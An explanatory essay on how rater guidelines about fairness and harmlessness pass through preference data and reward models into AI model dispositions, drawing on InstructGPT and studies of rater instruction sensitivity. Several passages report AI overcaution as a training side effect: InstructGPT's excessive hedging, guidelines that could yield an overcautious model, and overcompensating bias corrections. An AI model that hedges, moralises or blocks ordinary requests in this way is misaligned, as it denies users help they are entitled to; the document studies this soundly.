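# How Rater Guidelines on Fairness Become Dispositions of AI Models

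## What rater guidelines are and how they reach a model

Rater guidelines are the written instructions, definitions and examples that people use to judge an AI model's answers. Companies pay these people, called raters, to label data or choose the better of two answers. Increasingly, the same job is done by an AI rater, a language model that compares answers according to written principles. Developers train chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude on these choices, so a phrase like "be fair" or "avoid harm" in the instructions can become a habit of the finished product. That habit may differ from what the phrase's author intended. For example, if raters take fairness to mean protecting one group, and training exaggerates their choices, the model could take sides.

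Training of this kind starts from a base model, a language model that has learned from large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with text about faith-based charities, internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops. Post-training is all the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Only part of it uses raters' preferences. Lambert also lists instruction tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check.

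### From the text to the disposition

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides the standard procedure into four steps: raters rank responses, their rankings are pooled, a reward model is built, and reinforcement learning is applied. The written guidelines come before these steps, and the model's lasting behaviour results from them.

1. Someone writes the guideline, usually the team that will train the model.
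2. A rater reads it and decides what it means for the case in hand, which may be a case that the author never thought of.
3. The rater compares two answers to one prompt and marks one as better. The prompt, the answers and the mark make up a preference pair. Where several raters judge the same answers, the developer combines their verdicts, for example by majority.
4. The developer trains a reward model on the pairs. This is a second model that gives any answer a score, including answers that no rater has seen. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a reward model and trains the assistant straight on the pairs.
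5. In the version with a reward model, the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.
6. The trained model shows a disposition, a stable tendency that appears across many prompts, including prompts unlike those in its training data.

In the standard procedure, the reward model learns from the raters' choices, not from the wording of the guideline. If some other feature regularly accompanies those choices, the model can learn that feature instead of the principle the raters were applying.

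The classic case is OpenAI's InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had raters rank between four and nine answers to each prompt, then split each ranking into pairs, so that nine answers yielded 36. The researchers hired the raters through Upwork and Scale AI, favouring candidates who agreed with them about sensitive content and answer quality. They also wrote the labelling instructions and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. They acknowledged that the model had absorbed their own values and, by proxy, OpenAI's, writing that "we are aligning to our preferences". The raters' own views still had some influence, since they agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

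A flaw in InstructGPT suggests how a rater guideline might shape a model's behaviour. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately and listed the factors involved, though the pumpkin would very likely explode. Ouyang and colleagues had told raters to reward epistemic humility, or candour about the limits of one's knowledge. They suspect that raters therefore tended to favour hedged answers and that the reward model learned this preference. They report no experiment that varies the instruction, but they called for more study of how different instructions change the labels and, through them, the model. If they are right, a sensible instruction led the model to hedge too much, and an instruction to be fair could be overapplied in the same way.

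Whether the researchers' influence is a defect depends on what raters are for. Coyne describes three roles that raters can play. They can extend the designers' judgments to cases the designers have no time for, supply evidence about facts or a community's standards, or hold some authority to decide as representatives of the public. The wording of a question hints at the role. A rater who is asked "Which best fits company policy?" judges on the company's behalf, while one who is asked "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" reports on other people's views. InstructGPT is closest to the first role, given how the researchers chose and coached the raters. If a fairness guideline doesn't specify the role, some raters may apply the company's idea of fairness and others their own.

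### What published guidelines contain

*Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) includes a short harmlessness guideline. The rater must decide which of two answers is less likely to cause physical, emotional, psychological or social harm to anyone involved. Under the guideline's five points, the rater should choose peaceful, legal solutions, prefer answers that respect dignity and privacy, favour healing or constructive advice, give credit for emotional support or a referral to professionals, and avoid answers that spread stereotypes or biases. The rater picks the answer that violates these points least and briefly explains why. The guideline does not rank the five points or define a stereotype.

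Liu and colleagues did not use this text to train a model. In their method, a language model produces and scores its own preference pairs, and human raters labeled 1,000 of those pairs to check automatic verdicts. GPT-4, an OpenAI model that served as the AI rater, agreed with the humans on 87.4% of them. Liu and colleagues also list cases where GPT-4 and a human disagreed, most of which they consider very hard or even impossible to judge. In one, which asked why fewer women work in information technology, GPT-4 preferred an answer that cited discrimination, lower pay and biased funding, while the human preferred one that cited stereotypes, a lack of role models and girls' limited awareness of the careers available. It is hard to see how an instruction to "avoid stereotypes" could decide between those answers.

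The InstructGPT instructions have a similar clause, which counts not denigrating members of certain groups and not using biased language against a particular group as part of being "harmless". The excerpt Ouyang and colleagues print comes from the final evaluation of the model, where raters put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness for most tasks. Raters had put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data. Tracing the model's conduct to its source would therefore require the instructions from the training period, which changed as the project went on.

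*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a dataset from the chip maker NVIDIA, contains more than 40,000 comparisons collected from over 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. Raters flag and skip any task that requests unsafe content, whatever the user's intention, and this category includes "bias and stereotyping" as well as hate speech and harassment. For the remaining tasks, they rank answers by overall helpfulness, then correctness, then clarity, and should slightly prefer the shorter of two answers that seem tied. They can mark a refusal as unwarranted, but there is no separate item for fairness. The team also removed samples on which raters strongly disagreed.

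Such data presumably contain few direct lessons about contested questions of fairness. Yet two reward models that Wang and colleagues trained on them scored above 90% on the safety part of RM-Bench, a test for reward models. Both started from models that had already been post-trained, which probably explains their skill. So a tendency that appears after training on a set of ratings may not come from the guideline the raters followed.

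Some companies also publish a general statement of how their models should behave. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) has a section on fairness, which says the assistant should consider relevant context, ignore irrelevant details, and show no preference based on demographic details or protected traits unless law or context requires it. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that OpenAI trains models toward this text and evaluates them against it, and that the text's main readers are people. Anthropic wrote its counterpart, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), primarily for the model to read. In this field, a constitution is a written list or statement of principles used to train a model or instruct an AI rater.

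Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises that its models will always behave as the text describes. Anthropic writes that its constitution "directly shapes Claude's behavior" but that this behaviour might not always reflect the constitution's ideals. According to OpenAI, such gaps can arise because training can lag behind a revision of the text, can accidentally teach something inconsistent with it, and can never cover every situation. A model can also produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in a new situation. This matters for fairness because a model that has learned "apply one standard to everybody" and one that has learned "go easy on this group" may give the same answers to every prompt in the training set.

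### Four meanings of "fair"

People mean at least four things by "fair", and the published texts contain all of them.

In the fairness section of its Model Spec, OpenAI uses "fairness" to mean treating like cases alike. Its example is a student's proof of the Pythagorean theorem, which should get the same score whether the student is called Mike or Maria.

Protecting the weaker party is a different aim from treating people equally. Anthropic wants Claude to be more careful with risky medical information when the business deploying it warns that users may be emotionally vulnerable. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17. A commentary from the University of Oxford counts both protection from harm and equal treatment among the standards in Anthropic's constitution.

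The fifth point in Liu and colleagues' guideline is to avoid stereotypes. It covers what an answer implies about a group, even when nobody from that group is asking for anything.

Presenting each side is appropriate when a question is disputed. OpenAI wants its models to give a balanced account of whether to raise taxes on the wealthy, but to say plainly that tall people should be allowed to play sports, because balance there would be false neutrality. Anthropic lets Claude discuss the arguments about abortion but asks it, by default, not to offer any opinion of its own.

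The four readings often agree, but they can differ even on a short request, such as this one from a landlord: "My tenant, a single mother, is two months behind on rent. Write her a firm letter." A rater who wants like cases treated alike would expect the same letter that any tenant two months behind would get. A rater who wants to protect the weaker party would prefer a softer letter that proposes instalments and mentions where the tenant can find advice. A rater who guards against stereotypes would reject any hint that single mothers are unreliable with money, and might also object to the softer letter because it presumes that she is helpless. A rater who wants both sides heard would have the letter ask for her account, in case she is withholding rent over a broken boiler. All four could follow the instruction "be fair" and each mark a different answer as best. If raters' readings are evenly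 mixed, the preference pairs will be noisy. If most raters share one reading, the pairs will consistently favour it, even though the guideline never mentioned it.

### The swap test and its baseline

A swap test is the simplest way to look for such a lean. The tester gives the model two prompts that differ only in the group, party or side named, and compares the answers. For example, OpenAI marks it as a violation if the same proof earns 5 out of 5 under Mike's name and 4.5 under Maria's. A model's answers can vary from one attempt to the next, so a single gap of this size proves little, and a serious test needs many prompts and repeated runs.

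Side-taking means favouring one party, group or position where the task gives no reason to. Overcompensation means correcting for an expected bias so strongly that the correction creates the opposite bias. Suppose a developer discovers Maria's missing half point, tells raters to watch for bias against girls, and trains the model again. If Maria now gets 5 and Mike gets 4.5, the developer has overcompensated.

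In their texts, companies try to guard against this kind of excess. OpenAI accepts a warm yes when a user asks whether it is all right to celebrate Independence Day, and rejects an answer that recommends using the day to amplify underrepresented voices. Anthropic lists unrequested moralising and needless caveats among the faults it does not want in Claude. A lecture alone does not show that a model is taking sides, so a tester would have to swap in another country's national day and see whether the lecture disappears.

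Every such test has a baseline, a treatment that counts as correct, which is sometimes built into how the score is calculated. Ouyang and colleagues measured bias in InstructGPT with pairs of sentences and assumed that an unbiased model would find both sentences in a pair equally likely. By that standard, InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3, and one version looked more biased when the researchers instructed it to be respectful. They add that the instructed models seemed more certain of their outputs in general, whether or not those outputs were stereotyped. Because the score counts any preference between the two sentences as bias, it cannot distinguish this general certainty from prejudice.

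Hardly anyone disputes the baseline for the proof, but people can disagree about it for the landlord's letter. The model might offer instalments to a single mother but only a deadline when "single mother" is changed to "single father". A person who wants equal treatment will see this as taking sides. A person who wants disadvantage corrected may see it as a proper adjustment, if single mothers have more trouble finding another home, and may consider two identical letters biased.

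Equal treatment is a standard that outsiders can check, and it doesn't require the model to guess someone's circumstances from their group. This particular father, for example, may be the poorer of the two. The argument for correction is that treating people in unequal positions identically tends to leave them unequal. OpenAI describes the same disagreement in its example on affirmative action, where proponents want to level the playing field after historical inequalities and critics consider it discrimination to favour people by group identity. Advocates of correction also have to say how much is enough, because overcompensation can't be identified without a target. For advocates of equal treatment, the difficulty is deciding which cases are alike, since a group trait is sometimes relevant. The Model Spec allows for this with an exception for legal and contextual requirements, such as age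 limits.

Much of the dispute is about whether the swapped detail gives the model information relevant to the task. A tester can narrow the dispute by giving both parents the same income, the same children and the same prospects of finding another flat. If the gap closes, the model was probably responding to assumed hardship. If it stays, anyone who defends the softer letter has to defend a difference based on sex alone, which some people would do and many would not. The gap is the same size whoever judges it, but whether it counts as side-taking, overcompensation or fairness depends on the baseline, so a tester who uses any of those words should state the baseline.

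## How instructions change the labels people give

Survey researchers have known for decades that a small change to a question can change the answers. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) cites an example in which people answer differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements on television than when asked whether it should "allow" them, although the two questions mean nearly the same thing. The order of questions and answer options also affects answers, and questions of opinion are more sensitive than questions of fact. Some respondents save effort by giving an answer that seems good enough, which survey researchers call satisficing.

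Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, compares rating to answering a web survey, since in both cases a person looks at an item and picks from a fixed set of answers. Fairness is often a matter of opinion, so the wording of a fairness guideline is likely to affect the labels. Most experiments on this question have raters label posts for hate speech or offensive language, one post at a time. Some researchers then trained models on the labels, but these were small classifiers from an earlier period of AI, programs that sort text or images into categories. The results show that a difference in labels can carry over to a trained model, but they are a poor guide to the size of the effect in a current chat assistant.

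### Wording, definitions and examples

*Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* (Li, Papay and Klinger, 2025) is the most direct test of how wording affects labels. People in the United States rated how offensive a text was or named the emotion in it, with ten versions of the instruction for each task. Ten people judged each text under each version, and nobody saw more than one version of the same task.

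Most cosmetic changes, such as changing "or" to "and" in the list of labels, misspelling or capitalizing the labels, or telling people to be careful, had no detectable effect on the offensiveness ratings. Ratings did shift when the researchers renamed the labels, switched to a seven-point scale, reversed the order of the labels, asked for a confidence score, or added definitions of offensiveness and of each label. In the emotion task, however, a misspelling and the request to be careful both had an effect, while a definition of the task did not.

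These results are only a rough guide. Li and colleagues ran eighteen comparisons, so about one would look significant by chance, and their test treats the texts as independent although each person judged twenty of them. New labels also change the results partly because a seven-point scale offers answers that a five-point scale lacks. The finding about definitions is more relevant to rater guidelines, since a definition changes what the labels mean without changing the available answers. The researchers gave the same instructions to five language models, which responded more unevenly than people did and were more sensitive to typing errors and reversed labels.

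Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, also found that loose rewording had little effect. They asked raters to mark the important words in a film review or a common-sense question. Four vague versions of the instruction asked for "words" or "parts" that "support" the answer or are "critical for predicting" it, and the differences in what raters marked followed no meaningful pattern. But worked examples changed how much raters marked. Those who saw examples with whole phrases marked chose more text than those who saw only single words marked. Raters made the shortest selections when given a precise definition, which counted a word as important if removing it would lower their confidence in the answer.

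The precise definition also made raters agree more on some of the texts, but the examples did not. So examples can shift a group's average without changing how much its members disagree. If this holds for fairness guidelines, a developer who monitors only agreement between raters could miss bias introduced by the examples.

Raters can also copy unintended features of the examples they are given. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 datasets of test questions that crowd workers had written for language models. On average, about 73% of the examples in a dataset's instructions shared one pattern of words, and about 61% of the questions that workers wrote had the same pattern. In one dataset, 36% of the examples contained the phrase "What is the name", as did roughly 59% of the workers' questions. For two datasets, the researchers also found that the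 pattern was much rarer in questions written without examples, which is good evidence that the examples caused it.

When Parmar and colleagues trained models only on items that contained the copied pattern, the models scored higher on test items with the pattern than on items without it. Smaller models scored 55.9 out of 100 with the pattern and 42.2 without it. Larger models scored 54.5 and 50, though this average leaves out the dataset with the widest gap. Training on all the items narrowed the difference further.

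The workers on these datasets wrote items rather than judging them, and copying a phrase is probably easier than copying a verdict. Still, a fairness guideline could have the same problem. If every example of an unfair answer shows the same group as the victim, raters may learn to look for that group and miss unfairness to others. Whoever wrote the guideline might have chosen those examples only because they came to mind first.

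### Asking for an opinion or applying a rule

Dataset creators can write guidelines that ask raters for their own views or that have them apply someone else's rule. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call the first approach descriptive and the second prescriptive. The descriptive approach suits a researcher who wants to know what people believe about hate speech, while the prescriptive approach suits a social media company that needs a model to enforce its content policy. Röttger and colleagues complain that the creators of most datasets don't deliberately choose either approach, which leaves a mixture that is hard to use for any purpose.

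In their experiment, 60 raters in three groups of 20 labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not.

| Question | Further guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

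Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It is low for two of the groups because their raters would have agreed on about two thirds of the judgments by chance.

The raters given the short definition answered the rule-based question, yet they agreed no more than people who gave their personal feelings, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts divided them. Wording the question as a rule had little effect without detailed guidelines to explain the rule. Short published guidelines, such as the five points on harmlessness from Liu and colleagues, may therefore leave raters to use their own views. Content policies can be far longer, and Röttger and colleagues mention guidelines for Facebook's moderators that ran to 300 pages.

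Raters can agree with each other and still produce unfair labels, because if the detailed guideline favours one side, everyone who follows it closely will favour that side too. The prescriptive approach does give outsiders a written rule they can read and challenge. Röttger and colleagues add that no guideline covers every case, so some personal judgment always remains.

Raters can also become stricter or more lenient depending on how the question refers to the rule. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented four simple codes, for office or school clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and comments in an online forum. Each code banned three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. One group of raters never saw the code and only reported whether each feature was present. If a rater reported any of the three, the researchers counted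 a violation. A second group read the code and decided whether the item broke it. For each code, 20 people judged each of 2,000 items under each method.

Logically the two methods should give the same result, but the raters who reported features found more violations under all four codes. The average difference was below 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The two methods gave significantly different verdicts on 38% of the meals, and on 63% of the meals where the raters who reported features had disagreed with one another.

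Balagopalan and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap. Telling the first group what the judgments were about, for example that the clothes were for an office or school, did not remove it. It also made no difference whether the second group decided about "violation" or "compliance", or whether they gave their verdict before or after their reasons. The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a verdict could harm someone. Wrongly finding a violation may get the wearer of a skirt into trouble, while wrongly calling the skirt short only misdescribes it.

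Image and text classifiers trained on the feature reports learned the same strictness, and wrongly found violations more often than classifiers trained on direct verdicts. Their accuracy fell as much as if 20% to 40% noise had been added to the labels. This suggests one way a developer could unintentionally train an overcautious model. Raters might answer "Does this reply contain a stereotype?" and the developer might treat every yes as a breach of the rule against stereotypes. If the same raters had been asked directly whether each reply broke the rule, they would probably have excused some of them.

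### Telling raters who is speaking

An instruction can also try to correct a bias that raters are likely to have. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, started from existing datasets in which raters had often labelled tweets in African American English as offensive, including tweets whose wording speakers of the dialect consider harmless. A classifier trained on one such dataset wrongly flagged 46% of the inoffensive tweets in that dialect, compared with 9% of those in English associated with white speakers.

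The researchers then asked new raters whether each of 1,351 tweets offended them, and whether it could offend anyone. A control group saw only the tweet, a second group also saw its likely dialect, and a third also saw the likely race of its author. The second and third groups were also told that certain words are usually less toxic when a member of a minority uses them. Raters in the control group said that 42.5% of the tweets in African American English could offend someone, compared with 33.1% in the dialect group and 30.1% in the race group. The share that offended the raters themselves fell from 26.9% in the control group to 18.0% in the race group. It was 23.2% in the dialect group, which was not a statistically significant drop.

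This instruction is close to a fairness guideline, and it moved the labels in the intended direction. But it gave raters both a fact about the text's author and a hint about what to conclude from it, and the experiment can't show which mattered more. Sap and colleagues also note that raters may have been influenced by a wish not to seem prejudiced. About three quarters of the raters were white.

Whether the raters corrected a bias or overcompensated depends on the standard used to judge their labels. Sap and colleagues judge them by how the dialect's own speakers understand the tweets, so they count fewer offensive labels as an improvement. An advocate of equal treatment would object to the version that named the author's race, because it invites raters to treat identical tweets differently. Sap and colleagues set no target for the share of offensive labels, so the experiment can't show whether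 the raters went too far. They also didn't train a classifier on the new labels.

Information without advice may have a weaker effect. In *Whose truth is it anyway?*, van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues (2025) showed short political statements to about 2,000 people in the Netherlands and 2,000 in the United States. Some saw the name of the party that made the statement, while others saw only "X". They decided whether the speaker supported the policy, opposed it or took no position. Some statements were deliberately vague, such as one saying that many immigrants are crossing the border.

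Hiding the party's name did not reduce the influence of the raters' own ideology, which was small anyway. In an exploratory analysis, it slightly reduced how often people read a position into the vague statements, from about 85% of the time when they saw the party's name to about 80% when the speaker was "X". The task is too different from the tweet experiment for a direct comparison, but one would expect a smaller effect here if much of the change there came from the advice about minority speakers.

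### The layout of the form

Labels can change even when the guideline's wording stays the same. Kern and colleagues recruited 917 raters to label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language; a tweet could receive both labels. All the raters read the same definitions and examples, but the researchers randomly assigned the raters to five layouts of the form. Three raters judged each tweet in each layout.

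| Layout | Labelled hate speech | Labelled offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Both categories on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| A batch of tweets for hate speech, then the same batch for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| A batch of tweets for offensive language, then the same batch for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

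Fatigue may explain part of this pattern. In the two batch layouts, raters used each label less often when it came in the second round, after they had already gone through all their tweets once. Beck reports a separate analysis in which raters became slightly less likely to call a post hateful or offensive as the task went on. The single screen may have led some raters to save effort by ticking only one box when both applied. Kern and colleagues could not separate these explanations.

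The direction of a layout effect is hard to predict. In an earlier experiment that Kern and colleagues describe, Beck and others found that raters called 40.0% of tweets offensive when one screen asked about both hate speech and offensive language. With two screens, the figure was 35.4% if hate speech came first and 33.8% if it came second. Raters called the most tweets offensive with the single screen in the earlier experiment, but the fewest with it in the later one.

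Kern and colleagues also trained classifiers on the labels from each layout, using BERT, a small language model. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages a classifier's success rate on posts that have the label and on posts that don't. On a test set with labels from all five layouts, it ranged from 0.772 to 0.802 for offensive language and from 0.681 to 0.704 for hate speech. The classifiers' predictions differed more than one might expect from these scores. Agreement between pairs of classifiers, where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.68 to 0.90 for offensive language and from 0.75 to 0.84 for hate speech. Some of this disagreement would have arisen by chance even if the classifiers had been trained on identical labels.

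No classifier did better on test labels from its own layout than on labels from the others, which suggests that they had not each learned a distinct standard. The layout changed the labels noticeably but the classifiers only modestly. Tracing a model's tendency to its source therefore requires a record of the form raters used as well as the text of the guideline. An experiment on the wording of a fairness guideline would also have to keep the form fixed.

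### Raters without a settled view

This assumes that the rater has a view for the instruction to influence. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that, on several issues, people's answers to the same political question asked months apart were only weakly related. Many apparently had no opinion and answered to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Other times, people form a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, which is why a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate" can lead to different choices.

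Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that both problems affect the data behind RLHF. They searched two datasets of human ratings of AI answers and prompts for raters who had judged the same or very similar material more than once. One rater scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a standard greeting, at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a reworded version of much the same request. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of comparisons.

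The raters' instructions did not change, so these differences come from the wording of the prompts and the passage of time. They matter for guidelines because people without a firm view are presumably the easiest to influence.

The inconsistent raters also tended to give lower harm scores. In the dataset on harm, which had 100 raters, the less consistent raters scored prompts 13.2 points lower on a 100-point scale than those with below-average inconsistency. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Demographic and ideological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer could not screen for it by selecting raters on those traits.

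This is a large effect for a step that might look like routine data cleaning. The new verdicts aren't necessarily right, though. A rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may partly select people who are strict about everything. A developer who removed unreliable raters for good reasons could therefore get a more cautious model. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model.

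Consistency checks also miss cases where raters interpret a word differently but each applies their own interpretation consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may read as informative and another as emotionally supportive. Raters who interpret "fair" differently would likewise pass every repeat test if each kept to one interpretation.

### From single labels to preference pairs

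None of these experiments tested preference pairs, so their percentages don't apply there, though some of the mechanisms probably do. The evidence is also narrower than the number of studies suggests, because Kern et al., Röttger et al. and Sap et al. all drew tweets from the same 2017 collection.

A simple model helps to sort these effects. Suppose a rater privately scores how harmful an answer is, and call that score *h*. The rater labels a single answer harmful if *h* is greater than a threshold *t*. To choose the less harmful of answers A and B, the rater only compares *h*(A) with *h*(B), so the threshold doesn't matter. An instruction that makes raters stricter about everything would therefore change many single labels but few choices between pairs. The benefit of the doubt in the dress-code experiment looks like a shift in the threshold, and some of the layout effects may be too.

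The advice about African American English, by contrast, changed the scores themselves. It lowered the scores of some tweets and gave raters no reason to lower the others. In a preference pair, similar advice could reverse the choice when only one answer used the dialect. Detailed guidelines and one-sided examples could do the same by showing raters which features count.

The threshold matters again if the guideline includes a veto. Suppose raters must pick the more helpful answer unless it is harmful. They must then decide whether that answer is harmful, so a stricter reading of "harmful" can change their choice. The threshold also matters when raters discard unsafe items before comparing the rest, as they did for NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference.

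Psychologists have also found that people sometimes choose A over B yet rate B higher, so the model's comparison of two scores doesn't describe every choice. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete answers can be easier than judging an abstract question, and that preferences are probably stable where one answer is clearly better. On that view, changing a fairness guideline would have little effect on how people label a pair in which one answer is simply wrong. It would matter most where both answers are competent and differ mainly in how they treat someone, as with the firm and softer versions of the landlord's letter.

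## How raters apply fairness and harmlessness to a pair of answers

A rater may have to consider fairness, accuracy, kindness and caution when comparing two answers, but usually records only which answer is better, not why. If one answer is kinder and the other more even-handed, the rater has to decide which quality matters more, and broad principles such as "be fair" or "avoid harm" seldom include a rule for choosing between them.

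### A dispute over a deposit

In an invented example, a user writes that a tenant has moved out after two years, the landlord is keeping $600 of the deposit to repaint, and the tenant calls the marks on the walls ordinary wear. The user asks who is right. Answer A sides with the tenant, says the landlord should return the money, and explains how to file a claim. Answer B lists evidence that would help each party, such as dated photographs and the age of the paint, and concludes that the outcome depends on that evidence. It also remarks that tenants are often careless with walls.

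The guideline tells 100 raters to pick the fairer answer but doesn't define "fair". Each rater applies one of the four meanings that appear in published guidelines.

| Meaning of "fair" | Choice | Reason | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat like cases alike | B | B asks both parties for evidence, while A takes the tenant's word | 22 |
| Protect the weaker party | A | The landlord already holds the money | 36 |
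| Avoid stereotypes | A | B makes a sweeping remark about tenants | 24 |
| Present each side | B | Only B gives the landlord's case | 18 |

Of 100 raters, 60 chose A, the answer that sides with the tenant, but only 36 of them wanted to support the tenant. The other 24 chose A because of one careless sentence in B. Without that sentence, they would have had no reason to prefer either answer, and if they had split evenly, B would have won 52 to 48. The developer sees only the 60 to 40 result, and training may turn it into a stronger preference for the tenant's side.

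### Measuring raters' latitude

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, call this freedom discretion. They take the term from legal theory, where it describes a judge's room to decide when principles conflict or give no clear verdict. To measure it, they start from a list of principles and ask which answer in a pair each principle favours, if either. Every pair then falls into one of three classes:

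- Consensus: at least one principle favours an answer, and none favours the other.
- Conflict: at least two principles favour different answers.
- Indifference: no principle favours either answer.

In a consensus, a rater who follows the principles has nothing to decide. In a conflict, the rater has to rank the principles, and in a case of indifference, the rater has to choose on some other basis.

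Buyl and colleagues applied this scheme to two public safety datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF. Neither came with a full list of the principles behind it, so the researchers took 21 from Collective Constitutional AI, a project that drew up a constitution with public input. They then had GPT-4o decide which answer each principle favoured. The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of pairs.

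Buyl and colleagues call a rater's choice arbitrary when the principles agree on one answer and the rater chooses the other. In HH-RLHF, raters did this in 28.9% of the cases where the principles agreed. In the PKU dataset, they did it in 14.4% of such cases when choosing the better answer overall, 14.0% when choosing the safer one and 20.0% when choosing the more helpful one.

That word seems too strong. The datasets' creators had not given raters these 21 principles, and Anthropic had largely let its raters interpret harmlessness for themselves. A consensus can also rest on a single principle when the other 20 give no reason to prefer either answer. When GPT-4o acted as a rater, it went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, presumably because it was agreeing with its own earlier verdicts. Some of the 28.9% probably comes from differences between the raters' idea of harm and GPT-4o's.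 Buyl and colleagues accept that applying even a single principle, such as rejecting cruelty, can take discretion.

For pairs in conflict, the researchers worked out which principles the raters put first. Take two principles, *c* and *d*, and all the pairs in which they favour different answers. The supremacy of *c* over *d* is the share of those pairs in which the rater chose the answer that *c* favours. The researchers then gave each principle a weight *w*, much like a chess player's rating, and looked for the weights that best fit the observed shares under this formula:

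P(rater sides with *c* over *d*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w_c* − *w_d*))

When the weights are equal, the rater sides with *c* half the time. With a difference of 0.4, that rises to about 60%, and with a difference of 2, to about 88%.

In HH-RLHF, the principles with the greatest weight were rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech had the least weight, which is unsurprising in data about harm. No principle won every time. Raters with little guidance therefore already put avoiding racism and sexism ahead of several competing aims, and a developer who writes a guideline assuming that they neglect fairness could overcompensate.

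The ranking of principles also depends on what raters judge. In the PKU dataset, the order of 32.1% of all pairs of principles differed between raters' safety verdicts and their overall verdicts. The order of 25.6% differed between their helpfulness verdicts and their overall verdicts.

Buyl and colleagues also compared the raters' ranking of principles with models' rankings. Two reward models they trained on HH-RLHF ranked the principles fairly similarly to the raters, ordering 14.3% and 20.5% of pairs differently. Buyl and colleagues then used reward models of this kind to train two chat models, which ordered 71.2% and 43.9% of pairs differently from the raters, slightly more than before the training.

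This is weak evidence that the raters' priorities get lost between the reward model and the assistant. The researchers asked each chat model which of two answers was better, but did not examine the answers it wrote itself. One of the two models, Llama-3 8B, went against the consensus about two thirds of the time both before and after training. That is worse than chance, and it may simply mean that the model was bad at comparing answers.

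### Whose sense of fairness

Raters who read the same guideline can interpret fairness differently. In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Dorner and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,000 people through two crowdwork sites to compare social media comments, many of them toxic. The comments in each pair had similar meanings but mentioned different groups, and raters decided whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete one and keep the other. Each person judged 20 of 1,500 pairs, which the researchers had picked because earlier raters disagreed about them.

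Personal judgments varied with education and politics. People whose education ended with high school had 0.79 times the odds of accepting unequal treatment as people with a bachelor's degree. For example, if 30% of people with a bachelor's degree accepted it, about 25% of the high school group would. Independents had 0.81 times the odds of Democrats, while Republicans and Democrats did not differ significantly. Personal judgments also did not differ significantly by gender, race or LGBTQ+ identity. The subject of the comments mattered more than most of these traits. The odds of accepting unequal treatment were 0.68 times as high when the comments differed by gender as when they differed by race.

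According to the paper's table of odds, raters aged 38 and over had 0.85 times the odds of younger raters of accepting unequal treatment, although the paper's text describes the difference the other way round. When the same raters predicted how the average American would answer, the gap reversed, and the older raters had 1.27 times the odds of predicting acceptance. So the same change in a rater pool's age mix could shift the labels in opposite directions, depending on whether the guideline calls for raters' own opinions or their predictions of what most people think.

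Lerner and colleagues also trained small classifiers on different groups' predictions about the average American. On a test set with labels from all raters, classifiers trained on white raters' labels reached a balanced accuracy of 64.2%, and those trained on other raters' labels reached 58.3%, where guessing would give 50%. But the groups supplied different amounts of data, and a classifier was not usually best at predicting the labels of the group it was trained on. The experiment shows that the choice of raters can affect a small model, but not that the model learns those raters' idea of fairness.

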